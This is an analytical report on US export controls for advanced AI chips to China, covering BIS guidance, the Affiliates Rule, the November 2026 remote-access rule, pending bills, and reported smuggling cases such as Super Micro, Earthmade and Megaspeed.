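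### The guidance of 31 May 2026

On Friday 29 May 2026 an anonymous memo, "The floodgates have quietly opened", began to circulate in Washington. It argued that Chinese companies could now buy the best American chips almost anywhere outside China. People familiar with the matter told Hawkins that it was written by people outside the administration. BIS responded that Sunday with guidance that the headquarters test still applied to the strongest chips in every country outside the United States. BIS explained that its promise not to enforce the worldwide requirement did not cover chips for companies based in D:5 countries or Macau, or for their subsidiaries.

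The guidance left some doubt about whether it covered servers, which the EAR classifies separately from the chips inside them. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that it did. This mattered because Nvidia's chips usually reach customers inside servers assembled by other companies.

BIS also said that the licence requirement applied under section 742.6, which made it stricter than the 2023 version. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* that section 742.6 imposes strict liability, so a seller can break the rule without knowing who the buyer's parent is. Suppose a server maker, after a reasonable check, sells to a Singaporean company that turns out to have a parent in Shenzhen. The seller would have had a good defence under the 2023 text,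 but BIS could still penalise it under section 742.6.

The guidance did not settle what an "ultimate parent" is. Baker McKenzie notes that exporters have wondered since 2023 whether a company can have more than one. If a Chinese and an Emirati company each own half of a joint venture in Malaysia, the venture could have one ultimate parent in China, one in each country, or none. BIS arguably added to the doubt by once referring to entities with "ultimate parent companies", in the plural.

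BIS said that, "until further notice", "bona fide operators" did not have to stop using, storing or servicing chips that were already in data centres. It did not define "bona fide". The EAR normally forbids companies to use or service goods they know were exported illegally, and Baker McKenzie reads the statement as relief from that prohibition. BIS did not mention relief for the original sellers, whom it directed to its procedure for reporting their own violations.

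### Whether the gap existed

BIS says there was never a gap in the controls. An official told Hawkins that any company that had shipped these chips to Chinese firms without a licence, even before the guidance, had violated them. Other Trump administration officials privately disagreed, believing that the May 2025 decisions had made the sales legal until BIS issued the guidance a year later. Some export control practitioners took the same view.

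The text of the regulations supports BIS's position. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* that the May 2025 announcement neither formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule nor changed any licence requirement that predated it. The EAR therefore required a licence for sales to Chinese subsidiaries throughout. But it also required one for sales to wholly Singaporean companies, and nobody disputes that BIS was allowing those sales without one. The disagreement is about how far BIS had promised not to enforce the licence requirements.

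BIS argues that it had waived only the AI Diffusion Rule's new requirements, and that the headquarters test was not new. This reading is sensible, but BIS did not spell it out for a year. BIS also carelessly wrote in its November 2026 rule that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". If BIS was enforcing the headquarters test under section 742.6 throughout, it was enforcing part of the AI Diffusion Rule.

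A written reply from BIS to an exporter could settle much of the dispute. The anonymous memo claimed, without giving evidence, that BIS had sent one in the spring of 2026 confirming that a company needed no licence for Chinese customers in most countries. The BIS official denied that BIS had sent such a reply. When asked whether BIS had confirmed the loophole in some other written communication, the official said the agency was reviewing its records.

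### What Chinese companies bought

Nobody has published a contract, a shipment record or the name of a buyer. The only figure is an estimate of "hundreds of thousands" of chips, which the Reuters journalists Freifeld and Potkin attribute to one anonymous source in the chip industry. Chris McGuire, the former official who later criticised the H200 approvals, said Chinese companies had been buying "very likely at scale". Five days later, Hawkins reported that it was unclear whether any such sales had taken place.

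The estimate would matter a great deal if it were right, because 200,000 B200s equal roughly 450,000 H200s by TPP, several times what Nvidia appears to have shipped to China under licence in the quarter to October 2026.

There are reasons to doubt that overseas subsidiaries bought the chips without licences. Nvidia could not have sold to them directly, because the US government had sent it a letter imposing a separate licence requirement. The chips would have had to go through server makers, and Nvidia says its partners acted as though no loophole existed. Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying this, but some evidence supports it. Hawkins reports that some companies applied for licences to ship advanced Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia, which they probably wouldn't have done if they thought they didn't need them. Chinese companies could also rent the same chips from other owners, which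 seemed legally safer at the time, so they had less reason to risk buying them.

Some sales probably happened, since the argument was available for a year and the chips were valuable. But one unnamed source is not enough to quantify them.

### The test since November 2026

In the November 2026 rule, BIS treats the headquarters test as existing law and has based its new remote access controls on it. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also kept the worldwide reach that the AI Diffusion Rule gave the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so American law can still cover a chip made in Taiwan and sold in Malaysia.

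The November 2026 rule extended the licence requirement to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. A Chinese subsidiary there now benefits from hiding its parent only if it can pass as an American company. In Japan or Germany, the seller still has to find out who the buyer's ultimate parent is.

Even a seller who checks a buyer correctly may find that the test does not apply to it. The test depends on where a company is based, and a founder's nationality or a minority Chinese investor does not by itself make a company Chinese. As the test is worded, a company that began in China but has moved its real headquarters to Singapore, and has no Chinese parent, would seem to fall outside it.

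### Companies that listed companies own

National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that, historically, putting a company on the Entity List did not automatically restrict its legally separate subsidiaries. If BIS listed a Chinese chipmaker, a supplier could often keep selling to the chipmaker's unlisted subsidiary. The supplier was not allowed to knowingly send goods to the listed parent through that subsidiary, but it might have had no way to tell where they went next.

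An analysis by Kharon, which sells data that companies use to screen customers, found that a 50 percent rule would cover thousands of subsidiaries in nearly 100 jurisdictions. Almost none of these subsidiaries had ever appeared on a government list. Kharon stands to gain if exporters need more screening. Its count also includes companies with no connection to chips, so it is a better measure of the compliance problem than of how much technology reached China.

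On 29 September 2025 the Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50 percent or more. Listed parties are those on the Entity List or a separate list of military end users, and those sanctioned under certain programmes. BIS adds up the stakes of all listed owners, and a company covered by the rule also counts as a listed owner of any company in which it holds a stake.

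Suppose that A and B are Chinese companies on the Entity List, and that none of the companies below is on it:

| Company | Relevant owners | Stake that counts | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A 30%, B 20% | 50% | yes |
| D | C 60% | 60% | yes |
| E | C 40%, A 10% | 50% | yes |
| F | A 29%, B 20% | 49% | no |
| G | F 100% | 0% | no |

The rule covers D because C, which is already covered, owns 60 percent of it. Multiplying the percentages down the chain would wrongly exclude D, since A and B together own half of C and so have a combined economic interest of only 30 percent in D.

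F can escape the rule if A sells one percentage point of its 30 percent stake to an unlisted investor. The listed owners' combined stake then falls to 49 percent, and the rule no longer covers F or anything F owns. A and B could still appoint all of F's directors, because the rule is based on ownership, not control. National Law Review says that such ties may still call for closer checks. An exporter who knows that a listed company has a stake, but not how large it is, must find out, obtain a licence or find an exception before selling.

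The rule also excludes companies in the United States, whoever owns them, and doesn't require a licence for goods that a listed owner could buy without one.

### The trade truce and the suspension

The Affiliates Rule was in force from 29 September to 9 November 2025, before BIS suspended it. It had little effect on some buyers because a temporary licence, described by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, allowed certain otherwise restricted transactions until 28 November.

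The suspension was part of the truce that Trump and Xi Jinping reached in Busan, South Korea. In exchange, according to Squire Patton Boggs (2025), China suspended the rare earth export controls it had announced on 9 October 2025. It also agreed to issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users. The suspended rule was to return automatically after 9 November 2026 unless BIS acted again.

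On 23 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would last two more months, until 10 January 2027. BIS then extended the suspension to the same date in a rule that took effect on 9 November. BIS left the ownership test unchanged and put off considering the public comments on the original rule.

As of early December 2026, a listed company's unlisted subsidiary can still buy many goods that its parent cannot buy without a licence. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) points out that the existing lists and exporters' duties to check their customers still apply. The Affiliates Rule will return in January unless BIS extends the suspension again, and National Law Review expects the rule to remain a bargaining tool.

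### The STOP Shells bill

Congress could prevent the rule from being suspended in trade talks by writing it into law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *STOP Shells Act* (2025) would require the Commerce Department to apply a 50 percent test to owners on the Entity List and the military end-user list. Republican Keith Self and Democrat Ed Case introduced the bill on 17 July 2025, two months before the Affiliates Rule. The department could exempt individual companies on national security grounds after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments, and would have to notify Congress within two days. The department could not suspend the whole test as part of a trade deal.

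The bill has made little progress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee received it on the day it was introduced, and Congress Docket's bill-tracking entry, *STOP Shells Act* (2025), showed no further action as of June 2026. It is not among the three export control measures that Eastland reported as cleared for the annual defence bill in December. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, a week before the Affiliates Rule is due to return, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

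## Renting computing power in other countries

A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips in Malaysia can rent them there from a company that is allowed to buy them. The chips stay in Malaysia, and the finished AI model, a very large file, goes to China over the internet. Until November 2026, most of the industry treated this as lawful at any scale. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected rented foreign chips to supply about 24 percent of China's computing power by the end of 2026. The newsletter ChinaTalk puts the share at 40 percent.

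### Why renting was lawful

BIS said in an advisory opinion of January 2009 that a provider of computing capacity ships nothing to the user, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. As The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains, BIS treated software in much the same way. A company could let foreigners use a program on its American server if they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

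The trained model was not restricted either. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced models, but BIS never enforced it.

The 2009 opinion suited controls that were meant to prevent transfers of equipment and know-how. But the AI chip controls are meant to deny China computing power, and a rented H100 supplies as much computing power as an owned one. BIS nevertheless left the opinion in place when it introduced the chip controls in 2022 and tightened them in 2023.

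### Who owns the chips and who uses them

In a typical arrangement, a data centre operator with no Chinese parent buys the chips and supplies the building, power and cooling. A Chinese company rents the servers, so it never imports or owns the chips. Its engineers log in from China, copy their training data to the servers, train the model and download it. The operator does not need to know anything about training AI models.

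The largest reported case involves ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites reports that ByteDance was deploying about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. The build-out was worth more than $2.5 billion, or about $70,000 per chip, which would have to cover much more than the chips. Aolani's hardware was worth only about $100 million before the deal, so it could hardly have paid for the expansion itself, and lenders would have wanted a firm commitment from a large customer. Even if Aolani owns all the chips, ByteDance's contract probably made the build-out possible.

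Measured by total processing performance (TPP), 36,000 B200s equal about 82,000 H200s, so this one rental could provide about as much processing power as all the chips Nvidia appears to have sold to China under licence in the quarter to October 2026.

Smaller companies have used the same route. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai, had gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, bought the chips.

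The House Select Committee cites a report that Alibaba was training its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centres to use Nvidia chips. Alibaba's cloud business has six data centres in Malaysia, according to UA.News, but under the headquarters test it needs a licence to install restricted chips there. It is unclear how Alibaba got access to any newer chips. It could have rented them from another owner, installed them in its own data centres under licence, or bought them during the disputed gap in 2025 and 2026.

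All three cases are based on press reports, and none of the companies has published its contract. But the reports fit the broader pattern the committee describes, in which Chinese companies train their best models on American chips abroad and use domestic chips mainly to run less demanding models.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS announced the new rule on 15 November 2026 and published it four days later. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. BIS refers to AI in the text as "Super Intelligence", or "SI", because an executive order requires this.

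In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign that the agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule. BIS still has to interpret the rule and decide on licence applications, so any lack of enthusiasm there could greatly affect how the rule is applied.

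Julian Gewirtz, a former National Security Council official, told ChinaTalk that the wording was meant to show that the rule would last. He worried that President Trump, who was about to travel to China, had spoken that morning as if he didn't know about it. Trump had already suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a trade truce, so Beijing had reason to think the remote access rule might be negotiable too.

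The rule controls data centres, extends the licence requirement to five more countries and tightens checks on chips ordered from foreign foundries. It also repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights and its ranking of countries into tiers.

### The limit of 12 million TPP

Section 744.24 of the EAR requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre outside the United States if the exporter knows that the data centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The same rule applies to companies from Macau and the other D:5 countries.

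National Law Review has worked out how much hardware of each type it takes to exceed the limit:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP of each | Number that exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the H200 approvals, gave ChinaTalk similar figures for the limit, about 200 of the most advanced Blackwells or 800 H100s. ByteDance's reported 36,000 B200s come to 1.3 billion TPP, 108 times the limit. INF Tech's chips come to about seven times the limit.

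The limit is also low compared with earlier thresholds. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice as much. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. With servers and cooling, 758 H100s need only about 1 megawatt.

McGuire argues that the limit would significantly reduce China's access, because training or running a frontier model takes at least thousands of chips and possibly hundreds of thousands. But TPP measures how fast chips can work, so the rule limits how many chips a Chinese company can use at once, not how long it can use them. DeepSeek's technical report gives about 2.8 million chip-hours for training its V3 model on H800s, which process data as fast as H100s. At that rate, 757 H100s could do the same work in about five months, compared with two months on DeepSeek's 2,048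 chips. A company willing to wait could therefore still train a model of that size, but McGuire is probably right about the newest models, because developers now use far more computing power for their best ones.

A data centre that wants to exceed the limit can apply to BIS, which will decide case by case. On paper, this means that renting remains a more promising way than buying for Chinese companies to use Nvidia's newest chips, even above the limit. If a Chinese company wants to buy a B200 for its own use, whether in China or at a subsidiary in Germany, BIS presumes that it will refuse. BIS makes no such presumption if the same company wants to rent 1,000 B200s in a large German data centre where it is a minor customer.

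### Changes of use and checks on customers

The control also applies to chips that are already in a data centre. Suppose a German operator buys 5,000 B200s for European customers in March 2027 and leases 400 of them to Alibaba in June. The original sale needs no licence, but the lease gives Alibaba 14.4 million TPP, so the operator must obtain a licence before the lease begins. BIS places this duty on whoever makes the transfer, whether that is the owner, the operator or someone else. According to Morrison Foerster, the duty applies even if that party had no part in the original sale.

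A supplier that ships the chips without a licence must warn the recipient in advance that switching to the restricted use later needs BIS's approval, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

Exporters must also obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone based in China directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use unless the exporter can resolve the doubt before shipping. An operator that wants to protect its customers' privacy may therefore be unable to buy chips.

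BIS says it asks about ownership and control to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spin-offs. But the licence requirement depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. If Tencent owned 30 percent of a Singaporean AI company, the data centre's checks should reveal the stake, but the stake alone would not make the company Chinese. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the text suggests that a controlling party can count as a parent. Jones Day goes further and includes any company that Chinese owners control among the restricted customers. Until BIS clarifies this, a cautious supplier will probably treat both ownership and control as reasons to apply for a licence.

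### The exemption for recommender systems

The exemption for "commercial recommender systems" covers only systems whose sole purpose is to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. That seems to include ByteDance's system for choosing which videos to show. The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that the exemption excludes any system that incorporates a generative model. A video service that adds a language model to write captions or interpret a viewer's request could therefore lose the exemption, even if its system mostly ranks videos.

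It would be difficult to check how the chips are used. A tenant can use the same Nvidia chips to rank videos and later to train a language model, and an operator that rents out whole servers may not see which program is running. The exporter, which has to report the arrangement to BIS, knows even less, so BIS will depend heavily on the Chinese tenant's description of its own work.

### Several data centres and resellers

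The 12 million limit applies to each data centre or group of "linked data centers". BIS counts data centres as linked, whether physically or digitally, if their networks let them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole".

Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators, and the sites share no work. The company has 3,500 H100s in total, but each site provides 11.1 million TPP and stays below the limit, because the rule does not add together what one customer rents from unlinked data centres. If the company then connected all five sites to train one model, they would arguably become linked, even if the operators had never dealt with one another.

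Splitting computing power across sites does much less harm to a company that wants to run a finished model, because it can put a separate copy at each site and divide users among them. Splitting is harder on a large scale, because the limit covers everything a site provides to Chinese companies combined. To replace the reported 36,000 B200s without a licence, ByteDance would need 109 unlinked data centres with no other Chinese customers.

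A reseller makes violations harder to detect, though it does not change the legal position. If a Japanese operator rents 2,000 H100s to a Malaysian cloud company, which passes 900 of them on to a Chinese developer, the developer has indirect access to 14.2 million TPP, which is above the limit. But National Law Review describes the required checks as "two layers deep", from the exporter to the data centre and from the data centre to its customers. Here the data centre's customer is the Malaysian company, which may have no Chinese owners. The exporter and operator could still have "knowledge" if the reseller had no obvious use for so many chips, but they might reasonably suspect nothing if it had a convincing business of its own.

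According to the preamble that Holland & Knight quote, the BIS control also covers non-Chinese customers that train AI models for a Chinese company or provide models to one. This should stop a Chinese developer from hiring a Singaporean firm to train its models on rented chips. Read literally, it could also cover a French developer that publishes a model for anyone to download, if the developer knows that Chinese companies will use it. BIS probably did not intend this, but the words "providing SI models" do not rule it out.

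### Data centres inside the United States

A Chinese company can also rent chips in the United States, for example in a Virginia data centre. The new control in Section 744.24 covers exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. It does not apply to a chip that Nvidia delivers to an American data centre, because the chip has not left the United States, regardless of who uses it remotely.

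McGuire calls this a "huge loophole". He predicts that Chinese companies will move their rented computing from Johor, the Malaysian state with the largest cluster of new data centres, to northern Virginia. American operators have far more chips, so a Chinese company could easily replace what it loses in Malaysia.

The move would also put the tenants' data and models on servers within reach of American courts and investigators, and Washington could end their access with little warning. A company might accept those risks for a short training run but hesitate to rely on servers in Virginia for a service used by millions of people in China. American cloud companies might also decline such customers for fear of Congress. McGuire's prediction of a wholesale move therefore seems too strong, though the legal gap he describes is real.

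He says that the Commerce Department could close it immediately. The House Select Committee recommends doing so by restricting what "US persons", meaning American citizens, residents and companies, may do for Chinese customers. BIS set a precedent in its October 2022 controls, which limited the help that Americans could give to advanced chip factories in China. Such a restriction would apply to the American company that runs the data centre, even if no chip had crossed a border.

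### Whether BIS had the authority

WilmerHale doubts that the law clearly lets BIS impose every part of the new rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports and related transfers, but renting out a computer is a service. The objection is strongest where the operator is a foreign company and the chip never moves.

BIS has a good answer for new shipments, because the licence is for sending the chip and BIS has long restricted items based on what the recipient will do with them. The rule also has a reasonable basis when a data centre takes on Chinese customers later, since the EAR count a change in end use as a transfer within a country. The German operator in the earlier example would be changing how it uses its B200s, even if the chips did not move.

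The argument is much weaker for a data centre that was already serving Chinese customers and continues to do so, because it has not received a new chip or changed how it uses the old ones. The 90-day deadline of 17 February 2027 covers this situation, but WilmerHale could not find a prohibition underlying it. That may be why the threatened consequence is "future export restrictions". Even if BIS could not fine a Malaysian operator for continuing an old contract, it could refuse to license the operator's next order of chips, which is a serious threat to any operator that hopes to buy Nvidia's next generation.

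A separate dispute concerns BIS's claim that the 2023 control already covered chips for data centres whose main remote user was a Chinese company. This need not contradict the 2009 opinion, because BIS could argue that the opinion was about the operator's service, while the 2023 control was about the supplier's shipment. On that view, Aolani could lawfully rent chips to ByteDance, but a supplier that knew the chips were for ByteDance needed a licence to deliver them. The distinction makes legal sense, but it would have been far more convincing if BIS had explained it in 2023, when companies were deciding whether to build the data centres. Exporters had the 2009 opinion but not this explanation, even though BIS could see that the market was growing.

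The reported ByteDance deal would easily meet the 50 percent test if the new chips cost about 25 times as much as everything Aolani had before and ByteDance uses most of them. As BIS reads the 2023 control, suppliers would have violated it if they knew this, although many lawyers would have told them at the time that renting was allowed.

BIS urges companies to report themselves, and those that do usually receive a lower penalty. But they would also be accepting the agency's disputed reading of the 2023 control. McGuire told ChinaTalk that the government could use the same reading against Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer at the centre of a spying scandal that had just led Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign. He said it was not yet clear whether the government would enforce that reading.

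### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle most of the argument about future rentals by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS restrict access through the cloud in the same way as exports. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it was still not law in late November. Under the bill, BIS could require a licence without first identifying a shipment or a change of use, which would give it a much firmer basis for restricting access to chips that are already in place.

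BIS's earlier support for the bill does not prove that BIS thought it lacked the power it now claims, since an agency may ask Congress for clear authority even if it thinks it already has a weaker legal basis to act.

The Remote Access Security Act is not among the three measures that Eastland reported as cleared for the annual defence bill. One of those three, the AI OVERWATCH Act, now includes provisions on remote access, so Congress could still give BIS some of this authority through the defence bill. The Remote Access Security Act, like the STOP Shells bill, will lapse on 3 January 2027 if Congress has not passed it.

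### Malaysia's response

Malaysia has more to lose from the rule than most countries. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On 17 November, two days before the rule took effect, shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company tied to the industry, fell by as much as 19 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026).

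The Malaysian government said the next day that its data centres had to comply with the American rules. Its trade minister had also announced that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports. These disclosures could help expose missing chips, since a site that has resold half of its servers should use noticeably less power than one that still has them all. They would reveal little about remote access, because a chip uses about the same amount of electricity wherever its user is.

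## Smuggling of finished chips and servers

A Malaysian company that ships its Nvidia servers to Shenzhen without an American licence is diverting them, whereas renting the same servers to a Chinese developer is not smuggling. Some buyers plan the diversion from the start and lie to the seller, while others may buy honestly and resell later. Either way, the illegal step usually happens outside the United States, after the American seller has delivered the goods and been paid.

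The first sale looks the same whether or not the chips later go to China, so sales figures for a transit country are poor evidence of smuggling. Singapore was Nvidia's second-largest market by billing address in the fiscal year to January 2025, with just under $24 billion in sales. According to NBC Los Angeles' *Nvidia says it follows export laws ‘to the letter’*, the company said that many of these customers were subsidiaries of American firms and that the products were shipped elsewhere, including to the United States and Taiwan, but not to China. This is a good reason not to treat the $24 billion as a measure of smuggling, though Nvidia could account only for the first delivery.

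### The main criminal cases

The House Select Committee on the CCP lists most of the cases below, with their legal status up to April 2026.

| Case | Made public | Alleged value | Alleged transit through | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore servers | February 2025 | no figure in the committee's list | Singapore | nine arrests, three people charged |
| ALX Solutions | August 2025 | tens of millions of dollars | Singapore, Malaysia | two people charged |
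| Janford Realtor | November 2025 | $3.89 million in payments from China | Malaysia, Thailand | four people charged |
| Operation Gatekeeper | December 2025 | at least $160 million | no country in the committee's list | one guilty plea, two more people charged |
| Super Micro | March 2026 | $2.5 billion | Taiwan, Southeast Asia | one guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one man yet to appear in court |
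| Thai front companies | March 2026 | $170 million, for 750 servers | Thailand | three people charged with attempting to order the servers |
| Earthmade | October 2026 | more than $300 million | Malaysia, Singapore | one person charged |

These are allegations, except where a defendant has pleaded guilty. Prosecutors in Taiwan also charged nine people in September 2026 over illegal exports to China of the B300, one of Nvidia's newer chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

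### Where the checks failed

In most of these cases, the named customer was allegedly a front. Singapore's police raided 22 locations while investigating Dell and Super Micro servers whose supposed end user was a shell company called Luxuriate Your Life. The Janford defendants allegedly bought Nvidia chips through a property company in Tampa, Florida. A seller that asked why a property company needed data-centre processors would probably have stopped the sale, but other front companies have more believable businesses.

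Smugglers can also evade export controls by declaring a false destination. *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes the charges against Greg Lui, the owner of the Californian company Earthmade. Prosecutors say he told manufacturers that his servers were for users in Malaysia and Singapore, where they needed no licence. One order was for 27 servers with H100 chips, at about $7.6 million, and its packing list showed a shipment to Kuala Lumpur. According to the indictment, one of Lui's associates told a Malaysian official by email soon afterwards that all 27 had gone on to China. The alleged smuggling took place in 2023 and 2024, and prosecutors brought the charges in autumn 2026.

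Smugglers may also ship the goods under a false description. In the Operation Gatekeeper case, according to the committee, warehouse workers relabelled Nvidia chips with an invented brand name, "SANDKYAN", and the chips were declared as "adapters" on the export papers.

Payments often revealed more about who was really buying the goods than the paperwork did. ALX Solutions was allegedly paid by companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, although its stated customers were elsewhere. Earthmade allegedly received more than $176 million in 2024 from two Malaysian shipping companies, which were unlikely to be buying AI servers for their own use.

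Many of these signs were visible at the time, but to different companies. The manufacturer saw the order, a bank saw who paid, and a freight company saw where the boxes went next. Export controls put most of the duty to check on the exporter, which may have seen only the order.

### The Super Micro indictment

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a large American maker of AI servers. They also charged the company's Taiwan manager, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, and a contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian firm, which prosecutors call Company-1, ordered the servers as if for its own use. Many allegedly went from the United States to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1,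 which had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that "massive quantities" went to China, but the only amount they specify is at least $510 million between late April and mid-May 2025, so the $2.5 billion is better treated as an upper limit for this case. The hurry in those weeks may have been related to the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, which was due to take effect in mid-May.

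Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as Company-1's orders grew, and they put holds on shipments and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases so that Company-1 would appear to have enough data-centre space for its purchases. In the Earthmade case, by contrast, the manufacturers were allegedly deceived. Requiring exporters to check their customers is of limited use if a senior executive can overrule compliance staff.

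For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with dummy servers, non-working copies of machines that were already in China. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, security cameras filmed Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto some of the same dummies. The Justice Department has not said whether the dummies fooled the inspectors. It brought charges three months after the inspection.

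Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, including conspiracy to break export controls, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). A judge will sentence him in September 2027. His plea makes it much more likely that the diversion happened, but it does not prove what Liaw knew or did. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, and Chang had not appeared in court by October. Super Micro, which is not a defendant, says that the three men deceived it and that its current senior leaders knew nothing of the scheme.

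### DeepSeek and Blackwell chips

DeepSeek is the most prominent alleged user of smuggled chips. The Information reported in December 2025 that the company was developing its next major model on "several thousand" Nvidia Blackwell chips. In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and would probably remove technical signs of their use. Bloomberg reported in April that DeepSeek was hiring engineers for the site.

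BIS still applies a presumption of denial to exports of Blackwell chips to China, so if the chips are in Inner Mongolia, someone almost certainly broke American law. But the official was anonymous and published no evidence, and the job advertisements show only that DeepSeek has a data centre there. The number is plausible, since the Super Micro indictment mentions Blackwell B200s, but nobody has publicly connected those servers with DeepSeek. As of November 2026, BIS had not put the company on the Entity List.

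### The C4ADS investigation

Criminal cases cover only the smuggling that investigators have found. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group in Washington, searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers for further smuggling.

The Chinese records showed that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for a total of $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. Companies without proper credentials sold the chips as part of much larger contracts. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. These purchases cannot have been licensed H200 sales, because Nvidia shipped none until later in 2026. However, a purchase record alone does not show when a chip entered the country, and some restricted models, such as the A800, could be imported legally until October 2023.

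C4ADS found trade records of 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or about $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one of Earthmade's H100 servers. Prosecutors say one company diverted $510 million worth of goods in a few weeks, 38 times the total for all 50 shipments.

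C4ADS says its figures "almost certainly understate" the trade, which is very likely because it counted only chips that the records named explicitly. Its search would miss chips shipped as "adapters", and so would miss the most careful smugglers. The findings are good evidence that restricted chips reach military-linked universities and that the trade runs through more countries than the American indictments mention, but they are of little use for estimating the size of the trade.

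C4ADS also examined the ownership of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. It found a complicated set of owners who "may have ties" to China.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, according to press accounts that C4ADS cites. Its purchases were not suspicious in themselves, since cloud companies need many chips and, as Reuters points out, Singaporean companies generally needed no licence at the time.

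The purchases could still have been unlawful. US authorities have been investigating whether Megaspeed, or someone it supplied, sent chips to China. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was based in China, the headquarters test would have required a licence for every advanced chip it bought. BIS's disputed reading of the 2023 rule could also apply if Chinese customers rented most of the computing power.

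The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. According to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*, the department asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singapore's police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Singapore is separately investigating possible breaches of its own laws.

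Nvidia says that it cut off sales to Megaspeed in June 2025. Chris McGuire, the former official who has criticised other parts of the controls, says that Megaspeed kept buying chips afterwards, and has asked whether Nvidia's ban covered two related companies, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), a strongly partisan account, reports his comments, which the Commerce Department had not answered. Nvidia and McGuire could both be right, because the ban was company policy, and until BIS acted, a server maker or reseller with chips in stock could lawfully sell them to a Singaporean firm.

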